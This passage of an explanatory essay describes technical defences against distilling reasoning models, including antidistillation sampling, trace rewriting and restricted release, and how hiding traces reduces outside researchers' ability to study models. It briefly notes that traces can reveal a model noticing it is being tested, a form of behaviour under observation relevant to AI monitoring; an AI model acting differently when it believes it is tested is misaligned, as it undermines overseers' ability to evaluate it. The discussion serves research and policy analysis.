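Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to show customers the reasoning while making it poor training material. The teacher's owner chooses a task to protect, such as mathematics, and a proxy model to stand in for the unknown student. Let $\ell$ be the proxy's loss on that task, so that a higher $\ell$ means worse performance. For each token the teacher could write next, the method estimates $\Delta$, the rate at which training the proxy on that token would raise $\ell$. The teacher then draws its next token from

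$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) + \lambda\,\Delta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\right)$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the method gives to harming the student.

Calculating $\Delta$ directly would take a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues instead compute the gradient $g$ of the loss once and save a second copy of the proxy, shifted slightly in that direction, which makes it worse at the task. With $\theta_P$ for the proxy's parameters and $\epsilon$ for the size of the shift, the estimate is

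$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

A token scores highly if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. Each new token requires two extra runs of the proxy, which can be much smaller than the teacher.

As an invented example of the effect of $\lambda$, suppose the teacher gives an irrelevant word a probability of 0.01% at a temperature of 1. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0.5 for that word and zero for all others, its probability rises to only 0.016%. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 8 for that word, the probability rises to about 23%, and the reasoning fills with nonsense.

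Savani and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter teacher, with a proxy and a student of about three billion parameters from different model families. At one setting, the teacher still got 70% of the answers right, while a student trained on its traces did worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's text more random had the same effect on the student only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

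The defence makes reasoning traces harder to read than the accuracy figure suggests. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, a sample trace reads almost normally. At 71%, the trace for a question about selling paintings repeats the word "fiber" and apologises for being able to provide only "XML-RPC requests", though the teacher still gives the right answer. Few customers would pay for that reasoning, and many would also object to the lost accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests of such defences must also measure whether the traces are fluent and usable.

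Researchers in 2026 tried to avoid the damage by changing traces more selectively. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has produced it, which maintained or improved the teacher's accuracy. Students trained on the rewritten traces fell to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, which is close to random guessing. The rewriting can also embed a watermark. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of a trace, so that the trace stays coherent and the change is hard to notice. This matters because, according to the American agencies, Chinese companies check the answers they collect for countermeasures.

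These methods remain unproven against a large developer. The experiments use small models, and antidistillation sampling protects only the tasks that the model's owner includes in the loss. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the harm to a student model lasts through further training. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers, but it did not describe the safeguards.

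### What outside researchers lose

A full reasoning trace can show that a model guessed, took a shortcut or noticed that someone was testing it. The trace may not fully explain how the model reached its answer, but it gives researchers much more to examine than the answer alone. Anyone who runs DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3 can read all of its reasoning, while outsiders who test Claude or GPT through the public API usually cannot. Efforts to stop copying have made the leading American models harder to study, in this respect, than the models their developers say were copied from them.

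Savani and colleagues hoped that a technical defence would weaken the incentive to hide reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) pursues the same goal by rewriting traces so that they disrupt training but stay informative to human readers. The paper used similarity measures and human judges to check that the information was preserved. But it treats a model's "self-talk" as carrying little of the reasoning, and for a safety researcher, a remark that the task looks like a test could be the most important sentence in the trace. A rewritten trace is therefore a better substitute for the original when a customer is checking a calculation than when someone is investigating the model's behaviour.

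Developers could give vetted researchers the original traces under a confidentiality agreement. This would allow some independent checking, but the developer would decide who gets access, and other researchers could not repeat the work without the same permission. Publishing the traces would again let third parties use them for distillation. The *s1* project trained its model on only 1,000 examples, so a dataset large enough for a serious safety study could also be large enough to train a student model.

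### Restricted release

A developer can prevent copying through a public API by not offering one for its best model. It might instead sell access to a few hundred vetted organisations, with staff reviewing each customer's contract and monitoring its traffic. A stolen payment card would no longer be enough to get access, but the developer would still have to trust its customers not to pass on the model's answers.

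Anyone not on the list can't use the model, and university researchers, small companies and buyers in countries where the developer does little business are the least likely to get a place. Software teams that would have used the model to find flaws in their own products have to wait. The developer loses sales and hears from fewer people who might have found faults in the model. Anthropic's pause on general release has the same drawbacks, although the company adopted it because of its misuse filters.

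Restricting particular skills would affect fewer people. A developer can sell a model for general use but limit its most advanced hacking and biology abilities to vetted users. Honest security researchers and biologists would have to apply for access, while most customers would notice little.

Zhipu abandoned an attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, which suggests that restrictions on dangerous skills can stop another company from copying them. But Zhipu then turned to another American laboratory's model. One developer's restrictions therefore protect the public only as well as those of the least restrictive developer with a comparable model.
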